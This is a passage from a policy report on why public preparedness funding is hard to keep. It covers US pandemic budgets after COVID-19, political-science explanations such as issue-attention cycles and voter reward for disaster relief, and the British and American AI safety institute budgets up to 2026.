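BARDA and the stockpile have kept nearly all the funding they gained after 2019, so Yong's prediction that the world would end up where it started has not come true for them. Funding for staff in health departments and hospitals has not kept up with inflation. This difference between the two kinds of funding existed before COVID-19.

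Congress protected these budgets against the administration's wishes. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) sets out the White House's request for 2026. The White House asked for $750 million for the stockpile, a cut of 23 percent, and $1,783 million for a group of BARDA programmes that had received $2,148 million the year before. It would have given slightly more than the combined savings to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research on vaccines, drugs and tests. In the final law, BARDA and BioShield together received $1,850 million, more than the White House had requested for the whole group, and the stockpile received about a third more than the request. The White House also proposed to end the hospital programme, according to Infection Control Today's *The Chopping Block* (2025). It argued that states should decide what hospital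 preparedness they need and pay for it. The Senate committee instead proposed a small increase.

The House Appropriations Committee's bill for 2027 again favours medical products over spending on people. It would add $105 million for developing and buying vaccines, drugs and similar products, which the committee presents as strengthening biodefence. R&D World reports that the bill would also cut $237 million from hospital preparedness and $1 billion from CDC's total budget, although CDC's programmes for readiness and emerging threats would gain $184 million.

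In July 2026 ASPR published an estimate by several health agencies that they would need $66.9 billion for emergency vaccines, drugs and tests from 2025 to 2029. They would fall $33.5 billion short if funding stayed at the level of the 2026 request. BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of that gap, and its staff think it should receive $13.7 billion in 2027 alone. The agencies did not consider competing priorities when they made the estimate, and they acknowledge that appropriations have never met all of their requirements. An earlier edition put the need for 2023 to 2027 at $79.5 billion and the shortfall at $46.4 billion, according to Center Forward (2024), a Washington policy group. The shortfall is at least half of the need in both editions because the targets are ambitious, and it is not evidence that funding has fallen.

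An appropriation is also only permission to spend, and since 2025 it has been a less reliable guide to what agencies spend. In July 2025 the budget office released CDC's remaining preparedness money for the year, but except for salaries and administrative costs, CDC had to follow a spending plan agreed between the budget office and HHS. In foreign aid, Common Dreams' *Health Aid Cuts in Secret Trump Deals Will Inflict 'Preventable' Death, Disease* (2026) described an advocacy report's finding that the administration had underspent global health money by billions of dollars, although Congress had kept appropriations fairly constant.

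Senators seem to share the concern about unspent money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for 2027 tells agencies to report monthly on any continuing grant they have not renewed within 14 days of its due date, and to explain the delay. The table above therefore shows what Congress wanted to keep, but may overstate what health departments and companies received.

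### Lapse and reversal

Funding can disappear through a lapse or a reversal, and a budget chart may not show which occurred. In a lapse, a programme loses money or legal authority because nobody with power makes it a priority. In a reversal, a government decides that the work should stop or change, and acts on it. Lapses tend to be gradual and to follow fading attention, whereas reversals can be sudden and usually follow an election. The expiry of the preparedness law was a lapse, but most of the major losses since January 2025 have been reversals.

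The rescission of June 2023 was closer to a lapse, even though Congress voted for it. The debt-ceiling law cancelled about $27 billion of unspent COVID-19 money across the government. House Republicans wanted savings, and unspent emergency money was an easy place to find them. The White House protected $5 billion for a new generation of COVID-19 vaccines, but not the last two years of a CDC programme that paid health departments to hire disease investigators, who trace infections such as syphilis as well as COVID-19. The departments lost about $400 million because the negotiators wanted to reduce the deficit, not because they objected to disease investigation.

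In March 2025 HHS told state and local health departments that it was ending pandemic-era grants, and said it expected to recover about $11.4 billion. It explained that it would no longer waste money on "a non-existent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago." The department had a point, since Congress had provided the money for COVID-19. But some of the money was paying for other work. In Lubbock, Texas, three of the cancelled grants were helping to fund the response to a measles outbreak.

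Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued within days. A federal judge in Rhode Island temporarily blocked the cancellations in early April and in May issued a preliminary injunction protecting the states that had sued. Four local governments, including Harris County in Texas and Nashville in Tennessee, won similar protection from another court in June. The $11.4 billion that Abramsky counts as lost is the sum HHS set out to recover. The actual loss was probably smaller and fell mainly on places that did not sue.

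Cancelling the vaccine contracts reversed earlier policy but had little effect on total budgets. In May 2025 HHS withdrew awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for developing a bird flu vaccine with mRNA, the technology behind the most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines. In August it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines failed to protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the government would move to safer and broader technologies. Many vaccine researchers disputed this because the COVID-19 vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death, even though protection against infection faded quickly, and because mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design for a new virus.

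BARDA's annual appropriation barely changed after the contracts ended. In May, HHS had also announced $500 million for a universal vaccine programme that uses whole inactivated viruses, an older technique. This is a change in focus, so the table above doesn't show it.

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. In the order, he cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, political influence from its member states, and US dues that he called unfairly onerous compared with China's. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm argued that leaving international partnerships would make it harder to detect new threats. He also complained that the United States had never held a bipartisan inquiry into COVID-19 like the one after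 the September 11 attacks, a lapse that began well before 2025.

The White House pandemic office is a more ambiguous case. Congress created it through the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 to coordinate preparedness across the government. Nikki Romanik, who helped lead the office under Biden, wrote in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that it had grown to more than 20 experts. By her account, the new administration inherited six, and all of them had left by the end of June 2025. The senior biosecurity official at the National Security Council resigned in July. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) reports 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026. Romanik's higher figure may include staff on loan from other agencies.

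The office has no staff, even though the law requiring it is still in force and Congress never voted to close it. It is hard to tell from outside whether the White House decided to do without the office or never got round to appointing a director, though Romanik describes what happened as a dismantling.

The administration's reasons varied more than its critics sometimes imply. It said that the COVID-19 emergency was over, that one vaccine technology was a poor choice, that WHO had performed badly and that states should pay for their own hospitals. Someone could hold any of these views and still want to prepare for the next pandemic. Kennedy's remarks before his confirmation went further. According to Abramsky, he wanted to shift the country's research emphasis from infectious diseases to chronic conditions, which would make preparedness itself a lower priority.

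Public opinion may have made reversal easier. *Responding to Pandemic Risk* (Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues) argues that COVID-19 turned indifference to public health measures into active resistance in many societies. If that is right, the usual account, which assumes that people forget a crisis, needs correcting. Many Americans remembered COVID-19 well and resented how the government had handled it.

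### Foreign aid and the pandemic agreement

Total health aid rose and fell much more steeply than the regular American budget. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025) reports that aid, in 2023 dollars, peaked at $80.3 billion in 2021 and fell to $49.6 billion by 2024. The paper projected a further 22 percent fall in 2025, mainly because of announced American cuts. In October 2026, the same research institute put the 2025 fall at 12 percent and estimated another 5 percent fall in 2026 (*The State of Global Health Funding*, Think Global Health, 2026). The first estimate had relied on the cuts governments announced, and actual spending can differ considerably from such announcements.

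Applying the newer percentages to the 2024 figure gives about $41 billion for 2026. On that rough calculation, about four-fifths of the decline since 2021 had happened by the end of 2024, before the second Trump administration began. Most of that earlier decline was emergency money running out. The 2025 cuts then took health aid to its lowest level since 2012, below where it stood before COVID-19. These totals cover all health aid, from malaria to maternal care, and don't show changes in preparedness funding separately.

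Donors other than the United States mostly gave reasons unrelated to health for their cuts. IHME's *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025) found that leading donors cited higher defence spending after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the cost of resettling migrants at home. These cuts were deliberate but not aimed at preparedness, so they fall somewhere between lapse and reversal. Britain made the largest cut in dollar terms in 2026, reducing its health aid by 37 percent, or $891 million.

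In September 2026 Britain pledged up to £100 million towards the next strategy of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for early work on vaccines against epidemic diseases, according to a government statement reposted by Newsroom America (2026). It had pledged £160 million in 2022. In the same statement the government announced £78 million for the response to a single Ebola outbreak in Africa, almost as much as its new multi-year pledge to CEPI.

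The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, may be the most durable result of the crisis outside national budgets. It commits countries to strengthen surveillance and share vaccines and drugs more fairly, but sets no amount that any country must pay. It cannot open for signature until countries agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. In a July 2026 draft declaration (United Nations, 2026), governments were still awaiting the end of those negotiations and described the world as "still insufficiently prepared."

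Leaders met at the UN in September to discuss that declaration, and WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026) reported that they stressed the need for sustained investment. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October 2026. Decoster (2026), in *IHP news 902*, called it a small success at an extraordinarily difficult time for cooperation between countries.

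## Why preparedness money is hard to keep

Governments spend little on preparedness in ordinary years, and they also give up some of what they add in a crisis. These two patterns are easy to confuse, but an explanation of panic and neglect has to account for both. A cause that always keeps spending low can't by itself explain why spending rises and then falls. An explanation also has to fit American budgets, in which grants to health departments and hospitals shrank for years while spending on vaccines and drugs grew.

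### Public attention and the political agenda

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of fading attention in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay about the environment. He divided his "issue-attention cycle" into five stages:

1. Before the public notices a problem, it may already be severe, and experts may be alarmed.
2. A dramatic event brings alarm, along with enthusiasm about solving the problem quickly and without much disruption.
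3. People gradually realise that a solution would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. The problem receives little attention, with occasional revivals, but many of the agencies and programmes that governments created in the second stage carry on.

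Downs expected that, in the fifth stage, institutions would outlast the public's interest in them, so his account doesn't imply that everything returns to where it started. The state preparedness grants roughly followed this pattern after 2001.

Downs based the cycle on his impressions of one issue, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it on many in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using changes in US federal organisations as a measure of government activity. Activity rose and fell in waves, at different times in different policy areas, and peaked with public concern or just after it. This is good evidence that attention prompts governments to act, but weaker evidence about money, because an agency can survive for decades while its budget shrinks. Funding can also last after attention fades. Most of the new money that followed the anthrax letters was still in place four years later.

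In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the events that start such waves, comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. Such an event looks like evidence that existing policy has failed. Advocates who already have a proposal present it as the remedy, and they have to move fast because the opportunity is short. Opponents try to slow the process until the debate turns to costs, as in Downs's third stage.

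In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland called his original theory "at best incomplete" and stressed that an event may lead to no change at all. He acknowledged that nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until its effects appear, which limits the theory's use for prediction. COVID-19 fits his definition poorly because it unfolded over years and in every country.

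A new event can also draw money away from preparing for earlier ones. After the attacks of September 2001, federal attention moved to terrorism. Birkland and a colleague, in research summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, argue that this shift eroded the disaster management capacity that proved inadequate in Hurricane Katrina. Spending figures support this. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that federal spending on natural disaster preparedness, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. The same shift had brought the surge in biodefence funding, so the panic that increased biodefence budgets also contributed to the neglect of natural disaster preparedness.

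Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, proposed a theory with a different prediction in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), which they called "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. A legislature can debate only a few issues at a time, so it leaves the rest to specialised committees, agencies and interest groups, which mostly make small adjustments. Occasionally an event, or a new way of understanding a problem, brings an issue before the whole legislature, and policy changes a lot in a short time. Attention then moves on, and the new policy becomes the default. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes this as a jump from one stable system to another with much higher or lower output.

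Under this theory, losing attention can protect a budget because nobody is looking for a reason to change it. The theory also gives no reason to expect jumps at regular intervals. The state preparedness grants, which jumped once, in 2002, fit this theory better than they fit a cycle. The hospital grants fit it less well because cuts and inflation later erased most of their increase. A single series can't settle the question, because Baumgartner and Jones did not specify when jumps would come or in which direction. A better test is whether yearly changes across many budgets are mostly tiny, with a few enormous ones. Baumgartner and Jones found that pattern in their later work on federal spending.

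### What voters reward

Attention may explain when governments act, but not why they spend so much more on relief than on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief from natural disasters and $195 million on preparing for them, in 2008 dollars. Over a longer period that includes Katrina, federal spending on relief was about thirty times as high, according to Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*

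Healy and Malhotra looked for the reason in election results. They combined county votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage for nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and help for families. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, the county's disaster damage and its previous vote.

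Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000.

Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of damage. They found that a 1 percent increase in spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105 percent. Spending averaged $670 million over two cycles and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar. Levees and training remain useful for longer than one cycle, so they reached the $15 total by adding the benefits in later cycles, assuming a 4 percent interest rate and 6 percent annual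 depreciation.

The $15 figure, often quoted without caveats, is an average, and Healy and Malhotra expected the next dollar to achieve somewhat less if governments fund the most urgent projects first. Their standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle return, so preparedness very probably paid for itself, but how many times over is uncertain. The estimate also concerns floods, storms and earthquakes. The only health department programme in the data is an emergency fund, which they counted as relief rather than preparedness. Malhotra later applied the argument about voters to pandemics in Good Authority, but this remains an extrapolation.

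Healy and Malhotra also tested why voters ignored preparedness:

- Voters might credit a project to the wrong president, but projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than others.
- Voters might care only about the months before an election, but spending in the final year had much the same effect as spending over three years.
- Voters might notice only large projects, but these did no better.
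- Voters might prefer money that goes to individuals. This had some support, since direct payments won votes and collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so they could not tell whether voters would reward it in that form.

They had no measure of media coverage, so they could not rule out that voters simply never heard about preparedness.

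They also found that relief spending rose in counties that suffered more damage, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly, which does not fit the usual story of panic. Ordinary disasters apparently do little to prompt preparedness spending, and only very prominent ones such as Katrina seem to change priorities, perhaps briefly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which exaggerates the drop, but the drop is too large for the wording to explain all of it.

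More recent research suggests that voters do want preparedness. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 percent wanted the government to prioritise prevention, which the survey defined as spending ahead of a disaster, and 20 percent wanted it to prioritise relief. The preference largely held when respondents read a list of arguments for relief. When asked for their thoughts on disaster spending, before the survey had distinguished between prevention and relief, about as many people mentioned one as the other.

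Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention raised the share who would definitely vote for a governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. Because people may answer surveys more generously than they vote, Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the eleven that legislatures put on general election ballots, a slightly higher rate than for such referendums overall.

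When Bechtel and Mannino asked people to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median share for preparedness was 48 percent.

These results can be reconciled with the county data. Survey respondents learn what a governor spent on prevention, and referendum voters decide on the spending directly, but few voters in a presidential election know or think about levee budgets. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Most likely, voters like preparedness but seldom vote on it, so a politician who lets it decline will rarely lose votes as a result.

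Preparedness money may be easier to keep if voters can see what it pays for. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for local disaster preparedness and involved residents and businesses in the work. From the previous election to 2000, the Democratic vote share changed by 1.9 percent more in the party's favour in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra considered this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle, where the programme was credited with limiting the damage.

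### Why officials hold back

Politicians might underinvest in prevention even if every voter understood its value. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. Voters in the model are fully rational and certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect those leaders at very high rates and would punish any politician who spent more.

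If prevention spending is easy to misuse, voters may have reason to re-elect officials who spend too little on it. Suppose an official asks for a large sum to prevent a disaster that may never come. Voters can't tell whether the official is honest and wants to protect people, or is self-serving and wants the money for favoured contractors, so they may treat a large request as a bad sign. Honest officials who expect this ask for less than they think is needed, and voters re-elect them because low spending doesn't look suspicious.

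The survey evidence gives the model only mixed support. Respondents in Gilens and colleagues' survey did not find the risk of corruption an especially persuasive reason to prefer relief, and they favoured the governors who spent more on prevention. But they knew from the survey that the money had gone to prevention, which removed much of the uncertainty that the model depends on. The model also explains low spending better than it explains why spending rises and falls. To explain those changes, one would have to add that a recent disaster convinces voters the need is real, and that their suspicion returns as the memory fades.

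Successful prevention is also hard to recognise, because when an outbreak fails to spread, the public can't tell whether surveillance stopped it or it would have died out anyway. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, modelled an official who wants to keep their job and is judged only by results, because others can't see the official's ability or actions. If a crisis is rare enough, the official neglects prevention, even when the crisis would be catastrophic, and works on things that are more likely to show results. *Lesson‐Drawing from New Zealand and Covid‐19* notes that the costs of preparing are immediate, whereas the political rewards are uncertain and will probably go to a later government.

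Invisible success can't fully explain why preparedness money is hard to keep, because some programmes keep their funding despite it. Airport security gets little credit for attacks that never happen, but it received large investments after September 2001. Healy and Malhotra attribute the difference to visibility, since every passenger sees the screening. Armed forces also succeed when nobody attacks, but they have permanent staff, domestic suppliers and a recognised enemy. Programmes whose successes are invisible may therefore lose funding mainly when the public doesn't see their work either.

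### Temporary money and weak defenders

Emergency supplemental funding often pays for work that has to continue after the emergency. A health department with a regular budget of $10 million might receive an extra $5 million a year for five years and use it to hire epidemiologists. Their jobs end in the sixth year unless the legislature raises the regular budget by half, so supporters of preparedness have to win a new vote after attention has faded. Departments that expect this may hire on short contracts or buy equipment instead, which leaves them with less lasting capacity than the same money would have bought through the regular budget.

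CDC's five-year workforce grants carry this risk. Little systematic research exists on how often such jobs disappear. Expiry isn't inevitable, since Congress moved the global health security work it had funded after Ebola into the regular budget. Temporary money may also be all that is politically available, in which case five years of extra epidemiologists is better than none. The expiry of temporary money explains a fall after a surge better than most of the other mechanisms do, but it doesn't explain why legislatures choose temporary money.

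A related explanation is that preparedness has few organised defenders. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each gain a little. Everyone benefits slightly from disease surveillance, but hardly anyone lobbies for it. Companies that sell vaccines to the government stand to gain much more from each contract. This fits the American budgets, where money for medical products has lasted better than money for staff.

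Party politics also suggests that few votes depend on preparedness. *Analysing the engagement with pandemic preparedness, prevention and response*, a study of selected English-language party manifestos from 2024, found 33 that did not mention the subject. *Pandemic amnesia* describes its absence from Indonesia's presidential election that year. However, a party that leaves preparedness out of its manifesto may still fund it, and the contrast between funding for products and funding for staff has other possible causes. Congress may see vaccines for anthrax or smallpox as defence, and drug development can't easily be left to the states. Hospitals' powerful trade association also did not prevent the long decline of their preparedness grants, perhaps because those grants are a tiny part of hospital income.

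### Leaving preparedness to other countries

Stopping an outbreak early protects people in countries that paid nothing towards it. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues) gives the example of workers who collect bat droppings from a cave in Liberia. If protective equipment makes them less likely to catch a new virus, people in Egypt, Japan and Uruguay also become safer. Economists call this a global public good, because no country can be excluded from the benefit and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Each government has an incentive to let others pay, so together they spend too little.

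Fan and colleagues themselves doubt that the incentive to leave costs to others explains most of the shortfall. Laboratories, surveillance and trained staff bring large benefits to the country that pays for them, so a government acting only in its own interest should still buy a good deal of preparedness. They think that political incentives, short election cycles and divided responsibilities may matter more. American budgets support this view, since the grants that shrank paid for health departments and hospitals at home. The incentive to leave costs to others is also constant, so it explains the size of the Pandemic Fund's gap better than it explains why aid surges and then falls.

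### Backlash after COVID-19

Backlash depends on people remembering the pandemic, whereas the other mechanisms depend mostly on people forgetting or not noticing. Voters who resented school closures or vaccine mandates might oppose pandemic spending in general, and the politicians they elect might then cut it. The administration's stated reasons for its 2025 cuts make this plausible.

Polling suggests that support for pandemic prevention is broader than one might expect. In 2021, Gilens and colleagues found that majorities of Republicans and of Trump voters wanted to prioritise pandemic prevention over pandemic relief, and thought the government had spent too little on preparing before COVID-19. So did majorities of people with little trust in government and of people who rejected relying on experts. Democrats were still more likely than Republicans to put prevention first, by 0.16 on a scale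 from 0 to 1.

Support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, and support for relief fell by 3.0 points. Fading attention could explain these declines as easily as backlash could. In the 2023 survey, some respondents answered questions about natural disasters and others about public health disasters, and support for prevention spending was nearly identical in the two groups. A backlash specific to disease should have produced a gap between them.

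The survey predates the cuts of 2025 and did not cover mRNA vaccines, WHO or CDC, the targets of much of the resentment. People can favour preparing for pandemics and still distrust the institutions that do it. The Republican Congress kept BARDA and stockpile funding well above the White House's request for 2026, which also suggests that opposition was not uniform within the party. If backlash contributed to the cuts, it probably worked mainly through officials and committed activists rather than a general change in public opinion.

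### Signs to look for in other fields

Several of these mechanisms would produce the same falling budget, so the table lists a sign that would help distinguish each one from the others.

| Mechanism | Observable sign in another field |
|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Funding falls after news coverage and public concern do, although the risk hasn't changed |
| Focusing events | Soon after a sudden disaster, legislators fund proposals that advocates had prepared beforehand |
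| Punctuated equilibrium | One large jump in funding, then years of small changes, with no regular interval between jumps |
| Voters reward relief | Incumbents gain votes by compensating victims but not by preventing harm |
| Doubts about officials' motives | Officials who seek more prevention money lose support over suspected waste or favouritism |
| Invisible success | Supporters of cuts cite a long period without incidents as proof that the programme is unnecessary |
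| One-off money for permanent tasks | Staff lose their jobs when a temporary grant expires, without any vote to cut the work |
| Weak constituency | Work with well-organised suppliers keeps its funding while equally useful work without them loses it |
| Leaving costs to other countries | Governments contribute less when others contribute more, but protect work that mainly benefits their own citizens |
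| Partisan backlash | Support splits by party after a crisis, and cuts follow a change of government |

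## Government AI safety budgets from 2023 to 2026

The first AI safety institute opened in November 2023, so these institutes are too young to have budget series like those for the American preparedness grants. Their short record is more useful if one separately tracks each institute's funding, its government's priorities for it, its staff and leadership, and its publications. Each can change without the others, as when an institute loses its director but keeps its budget. The British and American institutes have the fullest records, and by late 2026 their fortunes had diverged sharply.

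### The British budget

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. The taskforce was meant to build Britain's capability in the technology as well as make it safe, but under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, it soon concentrated on safety. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park.

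The government promised at the time to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which sponsors the institute, allocated it £66 million for 2025–26 and described this as continued investment (DSIT, 2025). The original £100 million was start-up money rather than an annual budget, so the £66 million is not a one-third cut.

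In the June 2025 spending review, Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million for the institute over four years, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The detailed plans that DSIT (2025) published in October gave the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, 9 percent less than it had in 2025/26. According to a footnote, the money would "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about what £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is roughly 16 percent less than the institute's budget that year.

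Ministers had decided to hold the institute's budget level even though the department's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same period. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, would get 13 percent more in cash terms by 2029/30, and the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk projects, would more than double. The institute accounted for less than half of one percent of the department's research spending in 2025/26.

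A level budget may also be less generous for an institute that tests AI models than for most other bodies. Developers release more capable models every few months, so the institute probably has to do more work each year to maintain the same coverage. Still, £60 million was a lot by the standards of other governments, and the plan gave the institute four years of published figures. DSIT warned that these figures were a guide and that it might move money between years or away from work that was not producing results.

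The plan lasted a year, until HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, a few days before the Budget. The money was to pay for testing, research and technical standards. John Healey was chancellor by then.

The Treasury did not say in the announcement how many years the £120 million would cover, and the size of the increase depends heavily on that. The same announcement promised £10 million "per year" for research on how AI will change jobs, so the £120 million is more likely to be a total than an annual sum. There are several plausible ways to spread it:

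- Over the four years from 2026/27, it would add £30 million a year and bring the annual budget to £90 million.
- Over the three years from 2027/28, it would add £40 million a year, for a budget of £100 million.
- Over the two years to 2028/29, when the spending review's day-to-day budgets end, it would double the budget to £120 million a year, and the institute would then face a sudden drop unless ministers renewed the money.

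If all the extra money arrives by 2029/30, the institute will have £360 million over the four years instead of £240 million. That would more than reverse the planned real cut, but it would not determine the institute's funding after that.

### The rest of the October package

The £120 million was part of a £415 million package of four security measures. The largest was a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The other £65 million is to strengthen biological surveillance and develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against priority pathogens. The package also included £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and £60 million for national cyber defence, of which £25 million is for a fund for British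 companies working on AI and security.

The £165 million for biosecurity is hard to classify because it pays for surveillance and countermeasures before an outbreak, which are pandemic preparedness, but ministers announced it as protection against risks from AI. Anyone adding up public spending on the two problems could easily count it twice. The funding also shows that concern about AI can bring in money for pandemic preparedness when attention to pandemics is low. In the previous month, Britain had pledged less to CEPI, the international vaccine coalition, than it had in 2022.

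OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is up to twice what the government is putting in, but the two figures aren't comparable because credits cost a company less to provide than their stated value, and the companies can set their own prices. The credits also make the lab partly dependent on firms whose models the UK institute tests. The Treasury presented the credits as a vote of confidence in British expertise.

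### What the UK institute works on

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

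The AI Security Institute's original remit had included bias, as a harm to society, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to its removal. The AI Security Institute continued other AI safety work, including research on whether advanced models might escape human control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers working on how to make AI systems behave as intended. The institute had stopped working on discrimination, but for people mainly worried about catastrophic risks, the renaming changed less than the new name suggests.

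Two months later DSIT gave the institute its £66 million. The refocusing was mild, since the department at the time described the mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI, which would have fit the original institute equally well.

The institute's staffing and output do not seem to have suffered, though both are harder to measure than money. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from leading AI companies. It released Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, in 2024, and in December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarised two years of tests. In October 2026 the Treasury still described the institute's main work as testing AI and building a shared scientific understanding of it.

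### The American budget

The US AI Safety Institute began at almost the same time as the British one, with much less money. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, and in March 2024 Congress directed up to $10 million to it for fiscal year 2024. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its 2026 funding at $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, which amounts to a slow decline after inflation.

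This seems to conflict with the institute staff member's recollection, mentioned earlier, that Congress had never authorised or funded it. The explanation is probably that the centre doesn't get its own appropriation. Congress funds NIST's laboratories and attaches a statement explaining how it wants NIST to divide the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement for 2026, in which Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI and "up to" $10 million for new work through the centre. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less on the centre without going against that wording.

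Congress gave the institute even less direction in 2025 because it funded NIST through the year-long continuing resolution. The resolution did not provide the increase of close to $50 million that the Biden administration had requested that year for the institute and related work.

The Trump administration then proposed its own increase. In April 2026, it asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* by Gates and Szakal (2026). Both are NIST officials, and Gates runs its budget office. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing, puts the new total at $27 million. The difference seems to come from $947,000 of adjustments to NIST's existing AI budget, which Gates and Szakal include in the centre's increase. Under either total, the centre would get about two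 and a half times its 2026 budget.

Over the same year, NIST's total budget would fall 54 percent, from $1,847 million to $854 million. That figure exaggerates the contrast with the centre's increase, because about $663 million of NIST's 2026 money was for one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen, often at universities in their own states, and the administration did not ask for more of them. Another $175 million of the fall would come from ending a network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The laboratories, which include the US centre, would lose 14 percent.

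The request would still raise NIST's spending on AI by $17 million, to $73 million, while cutting quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. It would also pay for 34 new staff working on AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that it was hard to recruit experts who could earn far more in the private sector.

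Some of the increase may not count as safety spending. According to the House Science Committee, $11 million of it was for evaluating the capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats of American and foreign AI systems. An AI safety institute would do much of that work whatever it was called. A further $5 million was for research and for publishing evaluations of advanced models, to promote AI that protects free speech and American values. Gates and Szakal also describe the expansion as a way to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad. A donor estimating how much governments spend on preventing AI catastrophes could reasonably count most of the $28 million, or much less.

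### Congress and the 2027 budget

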